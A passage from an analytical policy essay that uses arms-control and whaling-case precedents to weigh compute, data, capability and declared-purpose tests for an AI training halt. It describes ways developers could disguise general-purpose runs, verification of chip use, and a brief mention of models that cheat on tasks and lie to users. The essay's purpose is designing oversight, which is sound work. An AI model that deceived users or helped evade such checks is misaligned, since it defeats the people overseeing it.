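The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem two months later, in July 1974, when they agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, but left peaceful explosions for a separate treaty. Without one, either side could have tested a larger weapon and described it as excavation. The treaty they signed in 1976 put the same limit on each peaceful explosion, so the cap applied whatever the purpose, as a FLOP limit would. Either side could set off a group of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1.5 megatons, as long as the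 other side could measure each one separately. If the group exceeded 150 kilotons in total, the other side could send observers.

Both treaties came into force only in 1990. The common limit removed the reason for mislabelling a large test, but a country could still learn a good deal about weapons from a peaceful explosion of 100 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 closed that gap by banning all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. China had wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions, but got a clause that lets a later review conference consider the question. Any change would require consensus and would have to rule out military benefits. The treaty has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

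Where two purposes required the same act, the drafters ended up regulating the act. They gave up little, because the American programme of civil explosions had ended in 1977, partly because few people wanted gas or harbours that might be radioactive, and the last Soviet civil explosion was in 1988. Enrichment also has both civil and military uses, but hundreds of reactors depend on it, and governments kept the exemption. Dropping peaceful exemptions from an AI halt would be closer to dropping the one for enrichment, because biologists and weather services already use large domain models.

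### The submarine gap

The NPT bans nuclear explosives, but not military uses such as submarine reactors. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement addressed such uses in paragraph 14, which lets a country take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military activity the treaty doesn't forbid. The declared purpose therefore exempts the material from inspection, even though that purpose doesn't have to be peaceful.

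*Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2017) sets out the conditions for exempting nuclear material from safeguards. Rockwood spent 28 years in the IAEA's legal office and was the principal author of the model Additional Protocol. The country must confirm that it has not promised to use this particular material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make weapons from it while safeguards are off. It must agree with the IAEA, as far as possible, on how long the exemption will last. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The country must also keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but the agency can't demand classified information about the military activity or the right to approve it.

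The point at which material leaves safeguards matters a great deal. In the late 1980s Canada considered sending uranium to a nuclear-armed country, which would enrich it and return it inside a submarine reactor. One option was to end safeguards while the uranium was still in Canada. IAEA staff preferred to end them as late as possible, after the finished fuel had come back. Before it abandoned its submarine plan, Canada also considered a direct deal between the two militaries that would have bypassed paragraph 14.

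A country that enriches its own submarine fuel poses a harder problem, because an early exemption could keep inspectors from seeing the enrichment. Brazil plans to make its own fuel, and its safeguards agreement provides for "special procedures" instead of withdrawing material from safeguards, since Brazil and Argentina regard propulsion as a peaceful use. Iran announced plans for a nuclear submarine in 2012 and returned to naval propulsion in 2016. Some submarine reactors use uranium enriched above 90%, so a country can cite its navy as a reason to enrich to weapon grade.

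No country had used paragraph 14 by 2017. Australia is the first serious candidate since then. In September 2021 it announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States. China has led the opposition. A critical paper that the IAEA circulated to its members estimates that the reactors will hold 4 tonnes of uranium enriched to between 93% and 97%, enough for 160 bombs, or 25 kilograms each. A 2023 workshop summary, also circulated by the IAEA, gives a lower estimate of 2 or more tonnes, or about 80 bombs at the same rate. Even that would be far more weapon-grade uranium than any country without nuclear weapons has held outside safeguards.

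The critics also object to the precedent. A 2025 paper in the same IAEA series calls a large transfer of such material from nuclear-armed states unprecedented, and warns that it could weaken the consistency of safeguards everywhere. If Australia may do this, another government with less honest intentions could ask for the same treatment.

The three AUKUS governments answer that Australia will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme. It will receive the reactors as complete, welded units that never need refuelling. Using the fuel in a weapon would require further chemical processing, in plants that Australia doesn't have and has promised not to build. The governments also say that paragraph 14 exists for this situation. Australia asked in 2023 to begin negotiating an arrangement with the IAEA.

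These answers are good ones for Australia itself. Removing the fuel from a sealed reactor would put a submarine out of service, and processing it would require a plant that other countries might well notice. The answers are less reassuring about the precedent, because a later applicant might not import sealed reactors. Australia seems to have seen the risk early. In 1978 it asked the IAEA to confirm that any use of paragraph 14 would go to the agency's board of governors. The director general replied that staff must report every such case to the board, which would then decide what to do.

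### Missile defence and the target's speed

Missile treaties rely less on declared purpose and more on performance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against strategic missiles, the long-range kind that the two countries aimed at each other. It left both free to build defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Such defences might also work against strategic missiles, so Article VI banned giving them that ability or testing them "in an ABM mode".

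The ban on tests was the useful half because outsiders can observe what a country fires an interceptor at, even though they can't see what the interceptor could do. The treaty did not define its phrase for these tests, so the United States issued its own interpretation in 1972, under which a test counted if the target flew like a strategic missile. American analysts later saw signs that the Soviet Union was using the radar of an air-defence system, the SA-5, to track missiles during tests. The United States complained, and the activity stopped.

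By the 1990s American engineers were developing faster defences against regional missiles, and the vague line was no longer enough. In September 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet states agreed on numerical limits. A defence with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres a second was lawful if its owner never tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Systems with faster interceptors had to meet the same target limits, but this did not automatically make them lawful, and each government had to judge its own.

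The two limits on targets roughly match, since a ballistic missile needs a speed of a little over 5 kilometres a second to fly 3,500 kilometres. A missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres reaches about 7 kilometres a second, which left a wide gap between the permitted targets and the missiles the treaty was mainly about.

The line still ruled out some tests of regional defences and allowed some that were relevant to strategic defence. Nobody could lawfully have tested a regional defence against a missile with a range between 3,500 and 5,500 kilometres, even though such missiles are below the usual definition of an intercontinental missile. Some older Soviet submarine missiles counted as strategic even though they flew less than 3,500 kilometres, so a lawful test could have resembled an attack by one of them. A system might also be able to stop a strategic missile without ever having been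 tested against one, as some American physicists warned at the time. In November 2020, long after the treaty had ended, the US Navy used an interceptor designed for regional defence to destroy an intercontinental-range target.

A rule that forbids a test gives developers a reason to build the ability and leave it untested. This was a real drawback in missile defence, because few generals would rely on an interceptor to protect a city if it had never been tested against the kind of missile it was meant to stop. An AI developer would lose much less by skipping the test, since it can often find out what a model does by using it. The 1997 agreements never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002.

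### Satellite launchers

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can usually also carry a warhead a long way. The engines, stages and guidance of satellite launchers and missiles have much in common, although a missile's warhead needs a re-entry vehicle to survive the fall through the atmosphere, and armies prefer fuel they can store. India used the first stage of its SLV-3 satellite launcher in the Agni missile, which it first tested in 1989.

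The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export arrangement that seven industrial countries set up in 1987, therefore treats space launchers and missiles alike. Its strictest category covers any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and it lists space launchers by name. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting such systems, whatever the buyer's intended use. The guidelines say the regime is not meant to impede national space programmes that could not contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but this assurance protects very little because nearly every launcher could contribute.

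Controls on missile technology can hinder peaceful space programs. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency and a Russian company over the sale of cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen. These engines are good for launching heavy satellites but poorly suited to missiles, because crews can't keep the fuel loaded for long. Russia then agreed to sell India finished engines without the technology to make them, and India didn't successfully fly its own until 2014.

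The regime restricts exports, so it does not stop countries from developing rockets themselves. Its limits also encourage countries to design missiles that stay just below them. India and Russia gave their joint BrahMos cruise missile an official range of 290 kilometres, and announced longer-range versions after India joined the regime in 2016.

North Korea showed how much trouble distinctions based on purpose can cause, even in a short agreement. In February 2012 it promised the United States a moratorium on long-range missile launches. Within weeks it announced a satellite launch, insisting that this was not a missile launch, and went ahead in April. The rocket failed and the agreement collapsed. The UN Security Council had already removed the ambiguity in 2009 by banning any North Korean launch that used ballistic missile technology. The April launch clearly violated that ban, but North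 Korea launched again in December and put a satellite into orbit.

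## What would a rule based on declared purpose need?

A declared purpose is of little use if nobody can test it, as North Korea's satellite launches showed. An AI halt could still use a declared-purpose rule if inspectors could compare what a developer says with what it does.

Such a rule is attractive because it directly protects the scientific work that governments want to keep, such as protein design or weather forecasting. A limit of 10^24 FLOP forbids large biology models such as ESM3 and Evo 2, so drafters have to add exemptions for them. Governments also have to keep lowering a compute limit as training becomes more efficient, while a purpose rule has no such number to update.

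### A purpose belongs to the developer

A declared purpose describes what the developer intends, but other people can use the trained model for something else. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes a model that already works, and that someone can do it without knowing how the original developer built the model. The original developer may never hear of the change. For example, a company could train a language model to answer doctors' questions, honestly declare that purpose, and sell the model to a buyer who retrains it to do AI research. The declaration would have been true when the company made it, but it would no longer describe the model's use.

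European law handles part of this problem because a company that changes an AI system's purpose can take on the legal duties of its provider. That provides somebody to fine or sue, but it doesn't do much to prevent a model from existing. A purpose rule for a halt therefore needs a test that inspectors can apply before training, and conditions that bind whoever holds the model afterwards.

### How judges tested a research purpose

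The International Court of Justice has already had to test a stated purpose, in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The 1946 whaling convention lets a government give its citizens permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and soon began a research hunt in the Antarctic. In 2005 it started a larger programme, JARPA II, with a yearly target of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The convention allowed the sale of the meat. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that the hunt was not really for science.

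The judges asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They accepted those objectives without judging their scientific merit, and did not try to discover what Japanese officials privately wanted. A government often has several goals at once, and the judges held that a mixed motive did not by itself make a permit invalid. But the stated objectives alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so Japan could not kill extra whales to pay for the research. Japan also could not rely on its own opinion alone. As the government that had issued the permits, it had to explain the objective basis for them.

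Much of the case concerned sample sizes. One of Japan's aims was to detect changes in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. Its researchers calculated that to detect a decline of 1.5%, they would need 663 whales a year over six years, or 87 a year over twelve. The longer study would have killed about 1,040 whales in total instead of nearly 4,000. Japan chose six years for minke whales and twelve for the other two species, although it wanted to study how all three competed for food. Japan didn't explain the six-year choice in its research plan, and its lawyers gave inconsistent reasons in court.

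The samples of the larger whales were too small by Japan's own figures. Japan stated in its plan that researchers needed at least 131 of each species a year to measure one important trend, but it set the target at 50. It killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons. The minke catch averaged about 450 a year and fell to 103 in the 2012–13 season. Japan never revised its targets or objectives, and said that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the study ran longer or accepted less accuracy. The judges took this as further evidence that the minke target of 850 was more than the research needed.

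After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of the whales and did not address the programme's objectives. The programme also had no end date. In 2012 the head of Japan's fisheries agency told a parliamentary committee that the hunt was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat". The judges quoted this remark, but most of their reasoning concerned the research plan and how Japan had carried it out.

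The judges found by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, even though the programme broadly involved some. They ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more for JARPA II. They didn't have to establish that the hunt was commercial, because they read the convention's bans as covering all whaling except valid research and aboriginal subsistence hunting. A similar rule would let inspectors enforcing a halt refuse a training run that its declared purpose didn't explain, without having to prove what the developer was secretly building.

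### What Japan did next

Japan designed its next programme around the judgment. The programme had a twelve-year limit, a review after six years and a plan for missed targets, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research's *NEWREP-A (New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean)*. The yearly target was 333 minke whales, and the hunters caught exactly that number in each of four seasons. The target was 61% below JARPA II's, but the catch was only about a quarter below JARPA II's average catch. An expert panel of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) found the case for killing whales inadequate, according to the campaign group World Animal Protection's *Japan's whaling ambitions deemed 'inadequate'*.

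A second lawsuit would have been difficult because in October 2015 Japan excluded disputes about research on marine life from the cases it would automatically let the Court decide (ILA Reporter, *Whaling Case Revisited*, 2015). Japan left the IWC in 2019 and ended the programme. Openly commercial hunts followed in Japan's own waters (Yiallourides, *Understanding Japan's Resumption of Commercial Whaling under International Law*). Japanese researchers now count whales and study their populations in the Antarctic without killing them, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research's *JASS-A (Japanese Abundance and Stock-structure Surveys in the Antarctic) outline*.

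The judgment reduced the killing, but the applicant also learned from it how to write a better application. It came more than eight years after JARPA II began, which was still early enough to spare later whales. A similarly late ruling on a training run would leave the finished model in existence. A halt would therefore need the same kind of test before training, applied by a body whose authority the developer's government couldn't easily escape.

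### A consistency test for training runs

The halt proposals described earlier don't set out a test based on declared purpose in detail, so the version here is an illustration with invented developers and numbers. It applies the chemical treaty's idea that the types and quantities of chemicals must fit the stated purpose.

Inspectors would begin with the declared aim. "Medical research" is too vague, because almost any model could serve it. "Predict which mutations keep an enzyme stable above 60°C" is specific enough for an expert to work out what the project needs. The inspectors would then check the following features against it:

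- **Data.** The records should bear on the aim and have the declared form, such as protein sequences or scans.
- **Model size.** The developer should submit small trial runs that show how accuracy improves with size, so that inspectors can see why a smaller model wouldn't do. Japan failed to give this kind of explanation when it chose 663 whales over 87.
- **Compute.** The chips requested should roughly match what the model and data require.
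- **Output type.** The model should produce what the aim calls for and little else.
- **Staff.** The team should include people who can use the results. This is weak evidence, since the same engineers can train a protein model or a chatbot.

Two applicants ask for exceptions to a 10^24 limit:

| | Enzyme laboratory | X-ray company |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | Predict enzyme stability | Mark tumours on chest X-rays |
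| Data | 1.4 trillion protein tokens, used twice | 1 million X-rays, 1,000 tokens each |
| Parameters | 100 billion | 70 billion |
| Possible output tokens | About 30, mostly amino acids | 100,000, mostly word fragments |
| Chips requested | 1,024 H100s for 55 days | 2,048 H100s for 60 days |
| Staff | Engineers and protein chemists | Language-model engineers and one radiologist |

For the enzyme laboratory, the usual formula gives:

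6 × 10^11 × 2.8 × 10^12 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

At 40% of full speed, the chips it requests could perform about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. The extra 15% is a reasonable allowance for crashes and restarts. The data and output fit the aim, so the declaration is consistent if the trial runs show that a smaller model would be clearly worse.

The X-ray company has only a billion tokens of data, so one pass over them takes:

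6 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The chips the company requests could perform 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for 10,000 passes through the X-rays. Developers of image models often reuse their data many times, but after thousands of passes a model this large would mostly be memorising the X-rays. The same compute would train a language model of the same size on 10 trillion tokens of text, and a model that marks tumours doesn't need a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments. Inspectors should therefore refuse the exception. With 100 passes, the company would need only 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP and no exception, though it would still need ordinary approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

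A general-purpose model can pass this test if its declared aim is broad. Suppose a third developer wants to build an assistant that discusses any illness with any patient. The assistant needs a large language model, a great deal of ordinary text and the ability to write, so every feature fits the declared purpose. The Court did not have to judge the merit of Japan's aims because the convention already limited the exemption to science. A halt agreement would likewise need a closed list of permitted aims, excluding those that require broad ability. To write that list, drafters would again have to decide how much text or what kinds of output an aim may require.

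A developer could also start with a compute budget and then pick an accuracy target demanding enough to use it up. Australia accused Japan of similar backward reasoning, saying it chose 850 whales first and then picked statistical settings that produced that number. The judges thought the gaps in Japan's explanations supported this. Trial runs would make this harder for AI developers, but inspectors would also need experts who know how much accuracy biologists or doctors can use.

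### Who has to prove what?

Some applications will remain unclear after every check, so the agreement needs a default. It could permit domain training unless inspectors show that the model would be general-purpose, or forbid it unless the developer gets a licence by showing that the run fits a permitted aim.

Imagine that 100 developers apply in a year. Inspectors establish that 60 of the runs are harmless and that 5 would produce general-purpose models. They can't decide about the other 35, of which 33 are harmless and 2 are disguised general-purpose runs.

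| Default | Runs that go ahead | Harmless runs stopped | Disguised runs that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted unless shown to be general | 95 | 0 | 2 |
| Forbidden unless licensed | 60 | 33 | 0 |

The licensing rule stops about 17 harmless projects for each disguised one. That is justified if a disguised run could lead to a catastrophe, but much too strict if it would only produce another chatbot. Better inspection leaves fewer cases undecided, so either default does less harm.

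Judge Owada, who dissented in the whaling case, favoured something close to the permissive default. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the dissent, Owada argued that courts should presume a government grants research permits in good faith, and that Australia had to prove the hunt unreasonable. Owada also thought the judges had assessed a scientific programme without being qualified to do so. This is a serious worry for a halt too, because inspectors who know little about proteins could easily mistake an unusual design for a suspicious one.

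Even so, the developer can supply the proof more easily than inspectors can, because it has the data, the code and the results of its trial runs, and they see only what it shows them. Scher and colleagues would let the inspecting body refuse a run if the developer didn't give inspectors enough access to the data. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site, and either country's inspectors could withhold approval or demand changes.

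A licensing rule would be unfair if it required developers to prove that nobody could ever put a model to general use, because no one can prove that. It should require proof of specific facts, such as what the data contains and what the model can output. Small laboratories would also need a quick procedure, because a university can't spend months on paperwork for each run. The presumption of approval in Scher's draft could provide one for projects with carve-outs, but it shifts the burden of proof back to the inspectors. Limiting the presumption to models that can't produce language or code would be safer than extending it to everything with a medical label.

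The whaling convention left each government to license its own citizens, and Japan issued its permits to an institute that it subsidised and supervised. A government with a leading AI company would have a similar conflict of interest. Scher's draft partly avoids this conflict by having an international technical body decide on carve-outs, subject to veto.

### Conditions after approval

A licence can limit what people do with a model, even though it can't fix the model's purpose. The strictest condition covers who holds the model's weights (its trained parameters). The enzyme laboratory could keep its weights on monitored servers, where outside researchers would submit sequences and receive predictions. If it published the weights instead, anyone could copy them, and no later condition would have much effect.

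Custody would hinder work in biology, where researchers routinely adapt each other's models. It is also less important for a model trained only on proteins, which is a poor starting point for a language model. A reasonable compromise would let developers publish models trained on sequences or sensor readings alone, and require custody for those also trained on a lot of text. If governments worried about biological weapons as well, they might want custody for some protein models too.

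Inspectors would need access to the model's weights without adding to the risk of a leak. Scher's draft lets the technical body request the finished model as well as checkpoints, and bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the site. Testing the finished model on the developer's own servers would avoid making another copy that somebody could steal.

Limits on retraining have to apply to all later training combined. Otherwise a developer could make ten changes of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, all below the draft's post-training ceiling of 10^23. The total would be 9 × 10^23, almost as much as the largest new run the draft would allow without a carve-out. The type of data also matters. A licence might let the enzyme laboratory add new protein sequences using up to 1% of the original compute, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, but require a fresh application before it added English text or computer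 code. The draft already has inspectors approve in advance a set of small changes that a developer may make during a run, and a licence could extend this to later updates.

Permission to train should expire quickly if the developer doesn't use it. If protein methods improved threefold each year, a run of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP that started two years late would be equivalent to a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at today's efficiency. Permission to keep and use the model could last longer, with regular reviews. The whaling judges thought a time frame with intermediate targets would have suited research better than JARPA II's open-ended plan.

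At renewal, inspectors could ask what the model had produced. The enzyme laboratory might show them proteins that it had made and tested. A developer shouldn't automatically lose its licence over a poor result, because honest research often fails. A large gap between the plan and what happened is more informative. If the laboratory used only a third of its allowance and reported that the model worked perfectly, its next allowance should be smaller. Refusing renewal would be most effective where the weights had stayed in custody, because inspectors could cut off access. Otherwise, copies of the model might survive an order to delete it.

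### Rules on use or rules on training

Wang and colleagues want law to target the uses and impacts of AI and to rely only sparingly on technical proxies such as compute, partly because people can dodge a rule about a technique. For example, European law on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, and seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be at least as risky. Developers could similarly dodge a consistency test by designing runs that look right on each listed feature.

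A declared-purpose rule relies on the use a developer predicts before training, whereas a law on lending or hiring applies to what a company actually does. The rule may sound closer than it is to what advocates of regulating use want. If the danger comes from actual use, governments can wait until that use occurs and then punish it.

Scher and colleagues answer that governments have to act "before dangerous AI systems have been trained". They most fear a system that pursues goals nobody intended and becomes able to disempower humanity. No user would have chosen that outcome, so a law about users' conduct would do little to prevent it.

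The disagreement is limited, because Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort if three conditions hold: rules on use are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits exceed its costs. They count loss of control over advanced AI among the catastrophic harms that might justify rules in advance, and compare it with nuclear safety, where governments don't wait for an accident before they regulate.

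The main question is then whether loss of control is plausible enough. Scher and colleagues point to current models that cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and to a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The misbehaviour is good evidence that developers can't fully control what they train but much weaker evidence that a future model could overpower everyone, and the survey records opinions about something that has never happened.

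Rules that apply outside training can do more to prevent the development of biological weapons. Wang and colleagues note that someone with a dangerous design still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and that governments can screen orders and license researchers. A government concerned only about biological misuse could put more effort into those controls and ask for purpose declarations only for the most capable biology models.

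## How would each test classify the same difficult models?

The compute, data, capability and purpose tests can classify the same training run differently. The six cases below are all hard to classify, so the results differ more often here than they would across typical training runs. Only the genome model, Evo 2, is real. The other five are invented because few figures have been published for such models, though three of them start from real language models.

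| Case | Starting point | New training data | New training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model (invented) | From scratch, 10 billion parameters | 17 trillion tokens of weather data | 1.02 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2 (real) | From scratch, 40 billion parameters | 9.3 trillion letters of DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Driving model (invented) | Llama 2 7B | 5 trillion tokens of video with some written commentary | 2.1 × 10^23 |
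| Theorem prover (invented) | DeepSeek-V3 | 200 billion tokens of computer-checked proofs | 4.4 × 10^22 |
| Medical assistant (invented) | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens of clinical text | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| Small general model (invented) | From scratch, 1.5 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens of general text | 9 × 10^21 |

The weather model is the same size as the largest version of *ORBIT-2* (2025), which turns coarse climate data into finer maps. Its 17 trillion tokens slightly exceed the 15 trillion used to train the language model Llama 3, but the comparison means little because the developer decides how large a patch of the map counts as one token. *AI for Biologists* (2026) makes a similar point about the protein model ESM3, which used about a twentieth as many tokens as Llama 3. A protein token and a text token don't carry the same amount of information.

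To compare the tests, we have to fix a version of each:

- The compute test uses the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues: 10^24 FLOP for new models and 10^23 for changes to old ones, with approval required above 10^22.
- The data test covers a model if its training used more than 10 billion tokens of human language or computer code (an invented cap). Data used to train the starting model count too.
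- The output test covers any model that can produce human language or code.
- The capability test covers models that score at least 4.0 on the scale by Burden and colleagues.
- The purpose test exempts a run with a specific aim in weather, biology, driving, mathematics or medicine, if its data, size and output fit that aim.

| Case | Compute | Data | Output | Capability | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
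| Weather model | Forbidden | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Evo 2 | Forbidden | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Driving model | Forbidden | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Theorem prover | Approval, or forbidden | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Exempt |
| Medical assistant | Approval | Covered | Covered | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| Small general model | Free | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered |

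The tests disagree on all six cases. Only the compute test blocks the weather model, which exceeds the limit by a tiny margin. If the weather service used 2% less data, the model would be practically the same but would need approval instead of a carve-out.

Evo 2 also exceeds the compute limit, by a factor of more than two. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, also describes a smaller version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, so the draft treaty would allow it with approval. Inspectors would want to know what the larger version adds, and could compare the two to find out. For example, the larger version's scores tracked the decay rates of human RNA more closely.

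The purpose test is harder to apply to Evo 2, because Brixi and colleagues aimed for "generalist capabilities over task-specific optimization". The model predicts the effects of mutations, finds genes and writes new genomes. These tasks are all biological, so a list of permitted aims could include them, but an official who insisted on a single narrow task would have to reject the model. Brixi and colleagues also call Evo 2 a "language model", which is another reason for a treaty to specify human language.

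The small general model is general by design, and its developer would say so, but it is too small for the compute test and too weak for the capability test. A DeepSeek-distilled model of the same size scored only 2.85 in the study by Burden and colleagues. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. A data or output test with no minimum size would therefore forbid thousands of student projects while preventing very little danger.

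### When an exempt model contains a general one

The driving model, the theorem prover and the medical assistant are harder to classify because each starts from a general-purpose language model. An exemption for medicine or driving would therefore cover products that contain the kind of model the halt is meant to restrict.

Inspectors would reach different conclusions about the medical assistant's training data depending on whether they examined only the company's training run or also the earlier training of Apertus. The company could truthfully say that its run used only clinical text. But Apertus had already learned from roughly 15 trillion tokens of mostly general text, so clinical text makes up less than 1% of all the data used to train the finished model.

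The capability test probably exempts the assistant because it would score too low, not because it is medical. Even the largest Llama 3.1 scored below 4.0, so a model based on Apertus probably would too. If the company trained a stronger language model on the same clinical data, the test might not exempt it.

Projects of this kind already exist, such as the protein version of LLaMA-7B in Epoch AI's survey. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) solved a similar problem by counting the science model Galactica under both language and biology. That works for a database, but a treaty has to either permit the training or forbid it.

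The draft treaty is stricter on the driving model than it would be on an identical model trained from scratch with more compute. Llama 2 predates the agreement, so the new training counts as post-training, and its 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP is twice the limit. Training the same model from scratch, including the language training that Meta had already done, would take about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the draft would allow it with approval because the limit for new models is higher. The company could avoid the post-training limit by obtaining a carve-out for self-driving vehicles, but a developer in a field without one would have a reason to waste compute by repeating earlier training.

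For the theorem prover, the result depends on what counts as training. Suppose the prover learns by reinforcement learning. It writes 2 trillion tokens of attempted proofs, a separate program checks them, and the developer trains it on the best 200 billion. Writing a token takes about two operations for each of the 37 billion parameters in use:

2 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The attempts alone exceed the post-training limit, while the training steps use less than half of it. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but is unclear about whether failed attempts count. They probably should, because otherwise a developer could use most of its compute to generate attempts and report only a small training run.

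The purpose test exempts the prover, but the data and output tests cover it because formal proofs are a kind of computer code. The concern behind covering it is reasonable, since practice at long chains of exact reasoning might also make the model better at programming.

A better test for all three models would measure how much general ability the new training adds. Under the draft, anyone may keep using DeepSeek-V3 and Apertus, so stopping a hospital from adapting one would not remove its existing general ability. Inspectors could run the same tests on the starting model before training and on each new version. If the medical assistant improved at reading patient records but not at programming or planning, its training would have added little that a halt needs to prevent. This comparison also avoids part of the usual difficulty with capability tests, since the starting model is available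 before training.

It would still miss some improvements. Heavy training on one subject can make a model worse at others, and a little extra training may bring those abilities back, so an unchanged score isn't proof that the model hasn't improved. Inspectors might also miss gains in abilities they didn't test.

The comparison can't justify training a new general-purpose base model for a domain product. A medical company might sincerely argue that it needs a stronger language model than any that existed when the halt began. If a medical carve-out allowed it to train one, the company would own a new frontier model. The draft doesn't rule this out, since it leaves "medical technology" undefined. A carve-out should therefore apply only to the domain training and never to a new base trained on language or code. The drawback is that medical assistants would have to rely on old language models for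 as long as the halt lasted, perhaps for decades.

### What inspectors can learn from the chips

All these verdicts depend on inspectors knowing what the developer is training. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called methods for checking chip use "early stage research" and described three approaches, which differ in how much they would help inspectors classify a model.

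One option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips with slow connections can still run finished models but are very inefficient for large training runs. The limit helps separate training from use, but it can't separate weather models from chatbots, because training either at scale requires fast connections.

Another option is to build chips that report their own workloads. These reports could be very detailed, but Scher doubts that current chips are secure enough, since a chip's owner may be a government that wants to falsify the reports.

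The third approach, repeating part of the declared work on other machines, is the most useful for a classification rule, though inspectors would still have to decide whether the declared data fit the stated aim.

Scher would also interview researchers and place auditors inside companies, much as two government inspectors work at every American nuclear power plant. An inspector might ask someone who had left a leading AI company whether their new start-up was really building a permitted product. But Scher wasn't sure these methods would work together to enforce the research ban.

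Honest developers can also misjudge their own models. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a law firm's guide, warns that the European test based on compute and output may cover specialised systems that companies do not consider general-purpose. Under a halt, such a company might start a forbidden training run before realising the rule applied to it.

### A layered rule

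An agreement could combine the tests, using each for the purpose it suits best. Like Heim and Koessler, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using compute mainly as a first filter. It calls 10^24 FLOP the most cautious of the three thresholds it considers, but warns that a threshold this low may create unnecessary burdens.

The following rule is an illustration and doesn't come from any existing proposal.

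| Size and type of run | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, without language or code | A declaration of the aim, data and output. Training may start after 14 days unless inspectors object |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, with language or code | The same declaration, written approval, and a test after each tenth of the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 with language or code | A licence, available only for listed aims, with the same tests if the model involves language or code |

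A run counts as involving language or code if the new data or the starting model's data exceed the cap of 10 billion tokens, or if the model can produce language or code. All changes to one model count towards a single total, as do attempts generated for reinforcement learning. An adapted model may score only slightly higher than its starting model on tests of general ability. A new general-purpose model must remain weaker than a reference model named in the treaty, and the developer cannot get a licence to train a larger one.

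The weather model needs a licence because its run is slightly above 10^24 FLOP. The service declares that the model will turn coarse forecasts into rainfall maps with a resolution of a few kilometres. Its data come from satellites and weather stations, and its output is a grid of numbers. To show that the model needs 10 billion parameters, the service trains smaller versions and compares their accuracy. (The real *ORBIT-2* came in four sizes, from 9.5 million to 10 billion parameters.) The inspectors search the data for disguised text, find that the chips requested match the declared run, and grant the licence. During training, they repeat a short part of the run on other machines. They don't need to test the model's general abilities, because it can't read questions or write answers.

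The medical company needs approval but no licence, because its run is below 10^23 FLOP. The company says the assistant will summarise hospital records and warn of dangerous drug combinations. The inspectors give Apertus a starting score of 3.2 and allow it to rise by up to 0.2 (both figures are invented). A sample of the data looks clinical, so they approve the run.

At the third checkpoint the score is 3.6, and most of the gain is in logic and mathematics. The inspectors pause the run and read the data more closely. A fifth of the "case discussions" turn out to be solutions to general reasoning problems, which a stronger model has rewritten to look like doctors' notes. The company replies that better reasoning improves diagnosis, which is probably true. But the company can't explain why its declared aim needs this much improvement outside medicine, so the inspectors end the run and the company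 has to delete the checkpoints.

### The errors that remain

For the six cases, the rule leaves one likely error and one that could develop later. The likely error involves the theorem prover, which needs a licence when its attempts are counted. Inspectors might refuse the licence because training on proofs had also made the model better at programming, and mathematicians would then lose a useful tool. The developer could offer to keep the model on monitored servers and release only proofs that the checking program accepts, which would prevent most other uses unless somebody stole the model.

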